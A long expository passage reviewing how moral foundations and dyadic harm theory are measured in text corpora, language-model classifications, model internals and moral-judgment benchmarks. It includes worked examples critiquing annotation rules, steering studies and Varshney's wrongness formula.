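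Personas offer another way to test whether a model's answers group into the five moral foundations. Costa and colleagues have published the ratings each model gave when playing 100 characters, which is enough data to check whether a character who scores high on one purity item also scores high on the others. If the answers did fall into five groups, that would show that the model has learned how moral opinions go together in people, or in writing about people, but not that its own judgments, when it plays no character, come from five separate concerns.

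## Moral foundations as labels for text and for model internals

Questionnaires need someone to answer them, so to study sermons, news and tweets, researchers turned each moral foundation into a label that a program or a reader could attach to a piece of text. Computer scientists later used the labelled text to train and test software, and to look for the foundations inside language models.

### From word lists to labelled posts

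The first tool was the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Graham, Haidt and Nosek introduced in 2009. It lists words for each foundation, and a program counts how many of them a text contains. Social scientists still use such dictionaries because they take few resources to run and are easy to inspect. But a word count ignores context, so it could count "pure" in an orange juice advertisement as a reference to moral purity.

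Later projects asked people to read whole passages. In 2020, Joe Hoover and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains tweets on seven subjects, including the 2016 US election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. In 2021, Frederic Hopp and colleagues built an extended dictionary from online workers' labels on passages from about 8,000 news documents. Jackson Trager and colleagues published a collection of comments from 12 Reddit forums about politics and everyday moral life in 2022.

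The labels differ slightly between the corpora. The Twitter corpus has a virtue and a vice for each foundation, such as purity and degradation. The Reddit corpus divides fairness into equality and proportionality, and adds a label, "thin morality", for moral comments that don't clearly fit a foundation. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) merged these labels into the five usual foundations and calculated how well the annotators agreed.

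| | Twitter | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 33,686 | 54,867 | 17,885 |
| Annotations | 128,454 | 73,001 | 61,226 |
| Annotators | 23 trained | 654 online workers | 6 trained |
| Agreement on care | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Agreement on fairness | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on loyalty | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on authority | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Agreement on purity | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

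The agreement index for a yes-or-no label is

2 × (share of pairs of answers that match) − 1

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when half the pairs match. Purity on Reddit has the highest score in the table, but purity is rare there, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that it is the easiest foundation to recognize. At least one coder marked purity in only 9.8% of the comments, according to *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers.

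Suppose three coders read 100 comments. In ten of them exactly one coder sees purity, and in the other 90 none do. No two coders ever agree that purity is present, yet 280 of the 300 pairs of answers match because both coders answered "no", and the index is 0.87. The real value of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence that the coders could agree on which comments were about purity.

Two other datasets contain rules instead of posts, with each rule labeled by the foundations it involves. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) has about 292,000 "rules of thumb" that online workers wrote about what people should or shouldn't do in everyday situations. The Moral Integrity Corpus (2022) has about 99,000, which workers wrote to explain what was acceptable or objectionable about a chatbot's reply. Developers can use these datasets to train a model to state the norm behind a judgment.

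With this method, workers do much of the moral interpretation when they write the rule, before anyone chooses a foundation. One worker who reads about the son who ate chicken might write "You should honour your father's memory", which suggests authority or loyalty. Another might write "You shouldn't defile yourself while in mourning", which suggests purity. A worker who knows what the Brahmins believed could write "You shouldn't endanger your father's soul", which might be labelled care. Each label could describe its rule accurately without showing why people condemn the son.

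### One sentence, two foundations

Skorski and Landowska illustrate authority with the sentence "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation". Respect for elders is about authority, but the appeal to the nation could also be about loyalty. A text in the Twitter and Reddit corpora can be labeled with both, because each foundation is a separate yes-or-no label.

Coders may still disagree. Suppose the first marks only authority, the second marks authority and loyalty, and the third marks nothing. The final labels depend on how the researcher combines these answers:

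- If one coder's mark is enough, the sentence counts as both authority and loyalty. Many researchers use this inclusive rule.
- If a majority must agree, it counts only as authority.
- If the researcher keeps only posts with a single clear label, the sentence may disappear from the dataset.

The last option removes the posts in which foundations occur together, so it makes them look more distinct than they are in ordinary writing. None of the options records whether the writer thinks disrespecting one's elders hurts anyone.

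### Why two studies of the same model disagree

In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska compared general-purpose language models with DeBERTa, a much smaller Microsoft model that they had trained on labelled posts. They measured performance with the F1 score. If *precision* is the share of a model's labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct labels that it finds, then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

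DeBERTa performed best on every foundation in both the Twitter and Reddit corpora. The general-purpose models missed loyalty and purity most often. On Reddit, GPT-4o mini missed about 90% of the posts labelled loyalty or purity.

A month later, the same researchers, Skorski and Landowska, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on the Twitter, Reddit and news texts. The models missed 19.4% of moral content on average, while human annotators missed 52.7%. The models had a higher false alarm rate, 16.1% against the annotators' 10.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 was in both studies, so comparing its results on the Twitter corpus shows how much the conclusion changed.

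| Foundation | DeBERTa, F1 | DeBERTa trained on the other corpus, F1 | Claude, F1 | Missed by Claude, July | Missed by Claude, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 25% | 7% |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 32% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 68% | 20% |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 58% | 15% |
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 65% | 8% |

The main change was to the answer key. In July, the researchers used the inclusive rule, which labeled a tweet as being about purity if any coder had marked it that way. If one coder did so by mistake, a model that correctly left out the label was scored as wrong.

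In August, they used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be true. Suppose 10% of tweets are about purity, and every coder notices half of these but also wrongly marks 5% of the others. If one coder out of three marks a tweet, the odds that it is about purity are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.5 / 0.05) × (0.5 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.31

which is a probability of about 24%. If two of the three mark it, the probability is about 85%. The inclusive rule treats both tweets as certain.

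This method handles disagreement better, but it probably favoured the language models. The researchers added each model to the pool of annotators, so its own answers helped determine the ground truth used to grade it. The news passages averaged only 1.3 human annotations each, so the model often supplied about half the evidence.

DeBERTa's advantage in July also came partly from learning the habits of one group of coders. When the researchers trained it on the other corpus, its F1 on Twitter fell for every foundation, and Claude beat it on fairness. More detailed instructions helped the language models detect more of the moral content, but sometimes caused too many false alarms. On Reddit, the share of loyalty posts that Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed fell from 58% to 26%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35% and its F1 fell.

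Purity was hard for the models even with the August answer key. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, they missed about 25% of purity cases and 10% of care cases. Today's models are much stronger and may do better, but researchers still have to decide whose labels count as correct.

Some of the models' supposed false alarms were reasonable. One Reddit commenter called a therapist "immoral and extremely disrespectful" for telling a friend about a patient. No coder had marked any foundation, which looks like an oversight. Claude marked all five, including purity, on the grounds that the commenter treated confidentiality as sacred. That is a generous reading of a complaint that the therapist had betrayed a patient. Someone who accepts Gray's theory could describe the whole case as one agent harming one victim.

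### What agreement between annotators can show

Good agreement between annotators would show that people can learn to apply the labels consistently. That is useful for comparing the moral language of two newspapers, but it isn't evidence that each label corresponds to a separate mental process. Viewers can agree on which films are westerns and which are musicals, for example, without using a separate mental process to enjoy each.

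The coders also started with Haidt's list and might have agreed just as well on labels for Shweder's three ethics. The labels also don't identify the writer's motive. A post that says "marriage is sacred" will probably get a purity label whether its author fears that divorce hurts children, thinks it angers God, or simply finds it degrading. Gray's and Haidt's theories disagree about which of these motives are possible without perceived harm, but the purity label doesn't distinguish between the motives.

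Researchers could make the corpora more informative by having a second group of coders record whom the writer sees as a victim and how badly that victim suffers. But a writer may have a victim in mind without mentioning one, so researchers would also need to ask the writers.

### Finding foundations in a network

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the foundations in models' activations. The first version, from January, covered two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A revision in May extended this to 14 models.

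They began with the Moral Foundations Vignettes and had GPT-5 mini write similar stories, which human experts reviewed, until they had about 200 for each foundation and 200 about ordinary social norms. A model processes text in a series of layers. At every layer, the researchers recorded the activations for the last token of each story and calculated

purity direction = average for purity stories − average for social-norm stories

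They then rescaled the direction to a length of 1. To score a new text, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and added the results.

A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough to show the method. If purity stories average (3, 1) and social-norm stories average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling. A post with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both groups of stories.

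The researchers tested the directions on posts from the Reddit corpus that had a single confident label. In the January version, they called the foundations "highly separable" in the models, but the revised figures show weaker separation. In the seven models without assistant training, authority was the easiest to separate from the comparison texts and loyalty the hardest. In a typical one, a randomly chosen authority post outscored a randomly chosen comparison text 61% of the time and a loyalty post did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

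The team also used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Some features in Llama had a clear moral meaning, such as one that responded to descriptions of extreme suffering, including rabbits being eaten alive by maggots. Others were only loosely connected to a foundation. GPT-5.1 assigned one feature to authority because the feature responded to polite expert advice, including a passage about dealing with clutter.

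To find out whether the directions affect a model's answers, the researchers added them to the activations while the model answered MFQ-2:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

In Llama, each unit of strength raised the care score by 0.24 points on the five-point scale, fairness and purity by 0.19 each, loyalty by 0.08, and authority by 0.04. When the researchers used the ten most relevant autoencoder features instead, the effect on authority rose to 0.23. They suggest that assistant training had mixed authority with ordinary obedience to instructions, which made authority harder to control separately.

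These effects are causal, and steering at this strength hardly reduced the models' scores on a general knowledge test. But the main test measured only each direction's effect on its matching foundation, so a direction that made a model agree more strongly with every statement would also have passed.

### How the foundations are arranged

The revised version also measured how far apart the foundations were. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, and purity was far from the others in 12. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, although moral foundations theory usually groups care with fairness. The foundations formed roughly three groups: care; fairness, loyalty and authority; and purity.

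Loyalty and authority are close to each other, much as they are in people's answers to MFQ-1, where they correlate at 0.88. Purity is isolated, which is less expected because people who score high on purity usually score high on loyalty and authority too.

Yu and colleagues concluded in January that their results supported pluralism over a single dimension of harm. In the revision's appendix, they caution that the arrangement of the foundations is not a direct test of Haidt's theory as an account of human morality. That caution is right, since, as with the patterns in Hopp and colleagues' brain scans, the differences between foundations could come from what the stories are about, even if everyone who condemned the acts did so because of harm.

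The researchers checked whether the groups of stories differed in length or in how positive their language was. They did not report controlling for perceived harm or severity. Thirty-nine people rated how wrong some of the acts were, but this was to check that GPT-5 mini's stories were about as serious as the originals. If the purity stories were more or less severe than the others, part of the purity direction could reflect severity. Gray and Keeney found the same problem in experiments on people.

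### Moral judgment or judgment in general?

Yu and colleagues compared moral stories with breaches of social norms, but their method could not show whether a model uses separate mechanisms to judge them. Liga, Yu and Magnini tested this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), using a different set of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

A component that affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to the moral content, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged, or only to the word "morally". To separate these explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs are about prudence, etiquette, beauty or the quality of evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising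 statistic before citing it. A third group describes good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

The researchers concentrated on *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on the worse phrase, but copied one head's output from its run on the better phrase. If the answer became more favourable, that head helped to produce the difference in judgment. Since some pairs produce larger effects in nearly every head, they calculated each head's share of the total:

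share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

For each model, the study tested the ten heads that an earlier search had identified as most specific to moral prompts. When the word "morally" was present, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The heads that had seemed specific to moral prompts were therefore part of a general system for evaluation.

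Disabling the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by about a fifth to a quarter, for moral and other norms alike. On 400 everyday scenarios from another dataset, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling ten random heads removed 1% to 3%.

Many supposedly moral autoencoder features responded mostly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a harvest sentence ending in "is morally" as for a sentence about cruelty that included the word, and they were nearly inactive for cruelty without it. A researcher who searched only with prompts containing "morally" could easily have mistaken them for features about morality.

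The models did distinguish between kinds of norms. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen for 81% to 92% of the phrases. In seven of the eight models where the researchers could test it, interfering with the direction for moral words weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% and other judgments less or not at all. So a model can represent an act as a moral matter and still evaluate it mostly through the same internal processes it uses to evaluate bad manners.

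That also makes the two studies compatible. Yu and colleagues found information about what kind of wrong a text describes, while Liga and colleagues found that models mostly share the process that turns such information into a verdict.

### Harm and severity

Liga and colleagues controlled for severity only in a secondary analysis. Their annotators rated how much worse the worse phrase in each pair was, but did not rate how much harm the acts caused. The annotators agreed rather poorly, with a coefficient of 0.335, where 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing moral pairs with other pairs with the same rated difference did not make the ten heads look specific to morality.

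The researchers came closest to varying harm in 23 sets of "twins", which differ in who bears the consequences. For example, a driver sets off with a child's seatbelt unfastened in one twin and their own unfastened in the other. The models often distinguished the good and bad versions more sharply when another person was at risk, and never clearly less sharply. This fits Pratt and colleagues' finding that people moralize health mainly when it affects others, but Haidt would expect it too.

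The study also can't show whether purity is separate from harm, because its moral pairs covered harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, but not purity. The instructions defined the moral standard as "effects on other people", so an annotator who followed them would have had trouble classifying a private, harmless act of defilement as a moral issue. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among their annotators shows that people saw the intended contrasts, not that the categories fit a theory of morality.

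The shared system is too general to be Gray's single template for moral judgment. That template is supposed to separate immoral acts from things that are merely bad, and the ten heads don't separate them. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect for winning or losing a raffle as for breaches of non-moral norms, although nobody in the raffle harms anyone.

A more relevant experiment would start with stories about purity and care that people rate as equally wrong but that differ in how much harm people see in them. Researchers could then find a direction for perceived harm in the model's activations, suppress it, and check whether the model still condemned the impure acts. If it did, that would suggest the model had learned from human writing to condemn impurity without relying on harm. Researchers would still need to test people to find out whether those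 who produced that writing judge the same way.

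## Tests and models of AI judgment built on harm

To find out whether a model condemns impure acts only when it connects them with harm, researchers have to know how harmful it rates each act. Few tests measure this. Many tests of language models involve harm, but most are *fixed-harm tests*, in which the researcher decides how much harm an act does. For example, a story might state that a runaway trolley will kill either five people or one. The researcher changes such facts and records how the model's verdict changes.

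A *perceived-harm test* asks the respondent whom an act hurts and how badly, then compares the answers with the respondent's moral verdicts. Only this kind of test follows dyadic morality theory, in which harm depends on what the person judging perceives. Whether the respondent or the researcher assesses the harm hardly matters in trolley problems, since everyone agrees that the trolley harms the people it hits, but it matters a great deal when a man burns a flag alone at home. A researcher would probably set the harm at zero, while a veteran might feel that the man has injured the country or wronged dead friends.

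### Stories with the harm written in

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a fixed-harm test built from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Five rules forbid harm: killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving someone of freedom or pleasure. The other five are about trust and include rules against cheating and deceiving.

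Each of the 1,367 scenarios describes a situation and two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. In the other 680, there are reasons against both actions. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. OpenAI models drafted most of the scenarios. Three annotators then marked which rules each action broke, with disagreements settled by majority.

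The researchers gave 28 models each scenario in six wordings. Most models chose the better action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the hard ones. But GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had firm preferences even in hard cases, and these preferences were largely the same. For instance, all four models preferred to refuse the mother's request.

The clear cases in MoralChoice that several models got wrong were often about sports or games, such as faking a foul in basketball. These acts break a rule without hurting anyone badly, so the models may have overlooked the wrong because the victim was hard to see. MoralChoice can't test this, because nobody asked the models whom they thought the player had harmed.

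The annotators' labels don't settle the question either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which also uses Gert's rules, explains killing as causing "permanent loss of consciousness". An annotator who thinks a dead father has already permanently lost consciousness would find that his son broke no harm rule by eating chicken, but a Brahmin annotator might well tick the rule against causing pain. The majority vote would then record one of these perceptions as a fact about the story.

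More recent work has measured only verdicts. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that wrongness ratings by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite depended on who the user was. These ratings don't show whether a change of user raised the models' estimates of harm or only made their judgments stricter.

### Varying who gets hurt and how

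In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) varied the harm more systematically. Their test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short stories about breaking one of three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against cannonballing into the pool. The stories differ in whether the act defeats the rule's purpose, who benefits, and who gets hurt and how much.

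In the property stories, a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's house or garden. Only 3% of participants thought it was acceptable for Hank to break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill Hank's son.

The test follows contractualism, the view that moral decisions should depend on what the people affected would agree to. The researchers prompted InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, with questions about the rule's purpose and the harms and benefits of breaking it, which raised its F1 score from 54% to 64%. Its verdict still matched that of most people in only 66% of the stories, while always answering that the rule should not be broken would have matched in 61%. Today's models are far more capable, so the test's design is of more lasting interest than these scores.

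Part of the study comes close to measuring perceived harm. Jin and colleagues took 100 people's estimates of how much someone would have to be paid to accept each kind of damage and compared them with InstructGPT's. The model estimated the cost of everyday actions fairly well but did much worse on the damage in Hank's stories, where an object might have sentimental value. These prices reflect how bad the loss is for the owner but not whether anyone meant to cause it, and Gray's definition of harm requires intent.

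Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied how the harm comes about. For *MoCa*, they collected 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and marked features such as whether the harm was a means to a good end or only a side effect. GPT-4 matched people's overall answers (yes, no or ambiguous) on 42% of the stories, the most of any model they tested.

Psychologists write such stories slowly, so Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in templates. One story is about Noor, an architect whose renovation of a park will deprive residents of it for a while. The templates vary three things:

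- The loss of the park is a means to the improvement or a side effect of it.
- The loss depends on what Noor does or would happen anyway.
- Noor renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

Each of the 50 scenarios therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, which makes 400 items. The researchers gave ten of the scenarios to 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both the people and the models judged an act less permissible when the harm was a means to an end, and when it was avoidable. Whether Noor caused the harm or let it happen made no clear difference.

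Both also thought Noor intended the harm more when it was a means to an end. This fits Gray's idea that people condemn intentional damage, but Fränken and colleagues took the distinction from older work on moral dilemmas, and many theories predict the same result.

Before the main experiment, 80 other people rated the harms and benefits from "very bad" to "very good", as a check that the two were of similar size. These ratings measure badness, not perceived harm, since people could rate the loss of a park as equally bad if a flood had caused it.

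### A ranking of harms

The most recent fixed-harm test is *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, August 2026). It tests "harm-centric" reasoning but draws its psychology from dual-process theory, in which a quick aversion to directly hurting someone competes with slower reasoning about consequences. *CORDA* gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, including ones about trolleys, overcrowded lifeboats, and fires that threaten both people and robots. The models chose an action first without guidance, then with instructions to follow a particular ranking of moral rules.

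Singh and colleagues report that nine of the ten models, without guidance, put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. They scored how well each model's choices fitted four different rankings, and nine models fitted best with a ranking that begins with avoiding direct harm. This result depends on comparing scores between rankings, but they also warn that those scores aren't comparable, partly because trained models satisfy some rankings more easily than others.

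Two trolley stories give better evidence. In both, the model can save five people by sacrificing one. All ten models pulled a lever to divert the trolley in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone onto the track, nine of the ten mostly did nothing, even when instructed to minimize the number of people harmed. The models evidently responded to how the harm came about as well as to how many people died. The researchers acknowledge that stronger models may behave differently.

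CORDA's rankings also put humans above animals and animals above robots, which fixes in advance who counts as vulnerable. Gray's theory leaves that to the judge. A model that treated robots as capable of suffering would lose marks on CORDA for doing so, and its score would look the same as that of a model that had misread the instructions.

### Gray's theory as a prompt

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, did draw on dyadic morality theory. They cite Schein and Gray's 2018 paper and turned its three ingredients into instructions for a model. Before judging a scenario, the model had to

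1. name any norm that someone might think the scenario violated;
2. identify people who might feel negative emotions; and
3. list possible physical or mental harm to any individual or to society.

The model then answered whether the scenario was "in line with morality". The researchers also wrote prompts for justice, deontology (an ethics of duties) and utilitarianism. In a variant of the dyadic prompt, they told the model to take the perspective of the English-speaking community.

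They tested these prompts on GPT-4 with 1,000 everyday scenarios sampled from each of three test sets. One was Social Chemistry 101, and the other two came from ETHICS, a 2021 collection of moral scenarios. The table gives averages over the three sets, scored against the annotators' verdicts. Precision and recall are for judgments that an act is wrong.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
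| No theory | 80.4% | 87.7% | 76.0% |
| Dyadic | 79.1% | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| Dyadic, English-speaking community | 85.5% | 97.3% | 88.9% |
| Justice | 88.0% | 95.5% | 89.8% |
| Deontology | 87.7% | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| Utilitarianism | 90.7% | 94.6% | 91.0% |

With the dyadic prompt, GPT-4 flagged nearly every act that annotators considered wrong, but also many innocent ones. It flagged playing baseball in a grandmother's backyard because someone might be irritated or hurt and something might get damaged. It also flagged taking out a phone at the cash register, but not when the prompt mentioned the English-speaking community.

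These false alarms probably come from the prompt more than from the theory. In the theory, the amount of harm people see matters, but the prompt was only about whether harm was possible, and it nearly always is. The prompt also left out the intentional agent, so an accident could count as much as an assault.

The instruction about emotions also differs from the theory. In the 2018 version, the person who judges has the negative feeling. Zhou and colleagues instead asked the model who else might feel bad, so the second step is largely another question about victims.

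The accuracy figures are not a reliable ranking of the moral theories. Every prompt made GPT-4 analyse the scenario before answering, and that alone may explain much of the improvement. The utilitarian prompt, which did best on average, had GPT-4 consider how pleasant the result was for the person in the scenario, so it also concerned harm. On Social Chemistry 101, the dyadic prompt for the English-speaking community had the highest accuracy, but it beat the utilitarian prompt by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000.

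A more informative experiment would remove one step at a time. If accuracy fell sharply without the question about harm but hardly changed without the questions about norms and emotions, the model's predictions would depend mostly on perceived harm. The researchers could also have checked whether the acts the model condemned were the ones for which it had listed serious harm.

Zhou and colleagues borrowed their test sets because they knew of no dataset derived from dyadic morality theory. Researchers had already labeled several large corpora using labels from Haidt's theory.

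### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

*Can AI language models replace human participants?*, which Gray co-authored with Dillion, Tandon and colleagues in July 2023, reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and average human ratings. The 464 scenarios came from five earlier papers, including the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car. Before rating them, the model received 16 other scenarios as examples.

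Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral judgments may be easy to predict because they depend heavily on whether a scenario contains an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. Models may be able to detect these features easily. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study didn't test it, because GPT-3.5 rated only how moral the acts were, not how harmful they were.

One of the mismatches suggests a limit to the hypothesis. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. If GPT-3.5 did not condemn them because it identified no victim, people may have been responding to disloyalty itself, as Haidt would expect. Gray could reply that people saw the coach's own players as victims and the model missed them. Without harm ratings from both people and the model, either explanation could be right.

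Later research shows that a model can miss an obvious victim. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of the same scenarios by altering a few words or even a single letter. For example, a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves became a person who pays off debts before buying food for their children.

| | Average human rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
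|---|---|---|
| Debts before things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Debts before food for their children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

Positive numbers mean the act was rated moral. People no longer approved of the act once children might go hungry, while GPT-4o mini's rating rose slightly. GPT-4o mini is a small, older model, and current models' ratings may well reflect the harm to the children. But the example shows that a model can match human ratings on familiar scenarios without taking into account who gets hurt.

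A high correlation also doesn't mean the ratings are the same. If people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower.

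### Asking models about harm

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer to a test of Gray's theory. It has models respond to stories about harm, unfairness and impurity, with separate ratings for wrongness, punishment, harm, bad consequences and behavioural intention. The ratings combine into two scores for each story:

condemnation = (wrongness + punishment) / 2

perceived harm = (harm + consequences) / 2

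The researchers then steered the models towards disgust. They cite Schein, Ritter and Gray's 2016 proposal that disgust makes people condemn an act by making them see more harm in it. The steering reliably increased condemnation, and the correlation between perceived harm and condemnation mostly persisted, especially in models that reason before they answer.

This result is compatible with Gray's proposal but isn't strong support for it. The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the stories. Suppose a model rates three stories 1, 3 and 5 for harm and 2, 4 and 6 for condemnation, and disgust then raises every condemnation score by one point but doesn't change the harm scores. The order is the same, so the correlation is still 1, but disgust has increased condemnation without increasing perceived harm, which would be evidence against Gray's proposal. To support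 the proposal, a study would have to show that the harm scores also rose, by enough to account for the extra condemnation.

The choice of stories also affects the correlation. Differences in severity could account for much of it, as they could for the correlation of 0.87 between people's ratings of harm and purity. Researchers studying purity should therefore calculate the correlation using only purity stories matched for severity.

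A model's harm ratings are also only answers to a question. If it has already called an act wrong, it may call the act harmful to be consistent, as people do in dyadic completion. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would remove the most direct influence of one answer on the other, though the model could still form a verdict as it reads the story.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used a text classifier, MoralBERT, to score how much models' arguments about moral dilemmas focused on harm. Acts tended to be rated less acceptable when the arguments focused more on harm, but the correlations were only −0.16 to −0.19, so this focus accounted for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. This is weak evidence either way about perceived harm, because how much a model writes about a harm can differ from how serious it judges the harm to be.

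### Varshney's formula

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, has written Gray's theory as mathematics. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, proposes that an AI system could read a description of an act, estimate a few quantities and calculate how wrong people would find it:

W = k(A × P × H)^α

W is perceived wrongness, A is how intentional the agent seems, P is how vulnerable the patient seems, and H is the harm that connects them. The weight k is above 1 for especially outrageous acts, such as breaking a sacred taboo, and below 1 for ordinary ones. The exponent α is a culture's general sensitivity to wrongdoing.

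The terms are multiplied to reflect the idea that an act is harmful only if every part of harm is present. If a man smashes a rock, P is 0, so W is 0, no matter how hard he hits it. If the terms were added, his intention alone would make the act somewhat wrong. The formula also fits the experiments with invented verbs, in which intention mattered more when the target cried than when the target laughed.

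Varshney adds separate rules for typecasting, completion and inferring intention from suffering, which a system would apply before calculating W. He presents the paper as a mathematical version of Gray's theory and offers no new evidence for the theory.

To get the numbers, Varshney suggests asking language models the questions that psychologists ask people, such as how capable a being is of feeling pain. The models would answer from a particular community's point of view, since an average over all cultures might not describe anyone. He acknowledges that models lean towards Western perspectives, as Zewail and colleagues found, so their estimates of what a Brahmin believes about a father's soul would need checking against answers from Brahmins.

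Some of the quantities need clearer definitions before anyone could measure them. The paper describes H both as the size of the harm and as the strength of the causal link. If H is only the strength of the causal link, a deliberate pinch and a deliberate stabbing of the same person have the same A, P and H, so k has to account for the whole difference between them.

The effect of the exponent α depends on the scale used to measure A, P and H. Varshney writes that a large α makes people outraged even at minor events. But if A, P and H run from 0 to 1, their product is below 1, and a larger exponent makes it smaller. A product of 0.045 becomes 0.002 when α is 2 and 0.21 when α is 0.5, the opposite of what he intends. On a scale from 1 to 7, a larger α would usually increase W, but P could never be 0, so smashing a rock would always be somewhat wrong. A scale from 0 to 10 would avoid both problems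 for most acts.

### Burning a flag in private

Ann, Ruth and Ben all hear about the man from the earlier example who burns a flag alone at home. They agree that he did it on purpose (A = 0.9) and that H is 0.5. They all belong to a culture where α is 1. The numbers are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ann sees hardly any victim and doesn't consider flags sacred. Ruth thinks of the soldiers who died for the country and feels that the man who burned the flag has wronged them. Ben, like Ann, sees hardly any victim, but he considers burning a flag a desecration.

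| | A | P | H | k | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.315 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.315 |

Ruth and Ben condemn the man equally, and seven times as strongly as Ann does. Ruth fits Gray's description, because she condemns the act on account of a victim. Ben is much closer to Haidt's, because nearly all his condemnation comes from the taboo. Someone who knew only that W was 0.315 couldn't tell whether Ruth or Ben had given the answer. If a language model gave it, they couldn't tell whether the model was judging like Ruth or like Ben.

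Changing how intentional the act was wouldn't help. If the man had accidentally knocked over a candle and A were 0.1, W would fall to 0.035 for both Ruth and Ben. Researchers would have to ask about victims directly or change what people believe about them. If Ruth came to think that nobody can wrong the dead, her P might fall to 0.1 and her W to 0.045, while Ben's W would stay at 0.315.

So the weight k lets taboo back into a theory that was supposed to explain it through harm. The formula still rules out condemnation when P is exactly 0, but that is a small restriction. With P at 0.001 and k at 700, W is again 0.315. In fact, for any act with some perceived harm, a researcher can always find a k that produces the observed wrongness:

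k = W / (A × P × H)^α

If researchers choose k this way for each act, no result can count against the formula. It becomes testable if they fix k in advance, for instance by setting it to 1 for every act. They could then measure A, P and H for many acts and check whether acts that break a taboo seem more wrong than the formula predicts. If so, something besides perceived harm adds to condemnation. Gray's theory, at least in its strong form, predicts no such gap once researchers measure perceived harm well.

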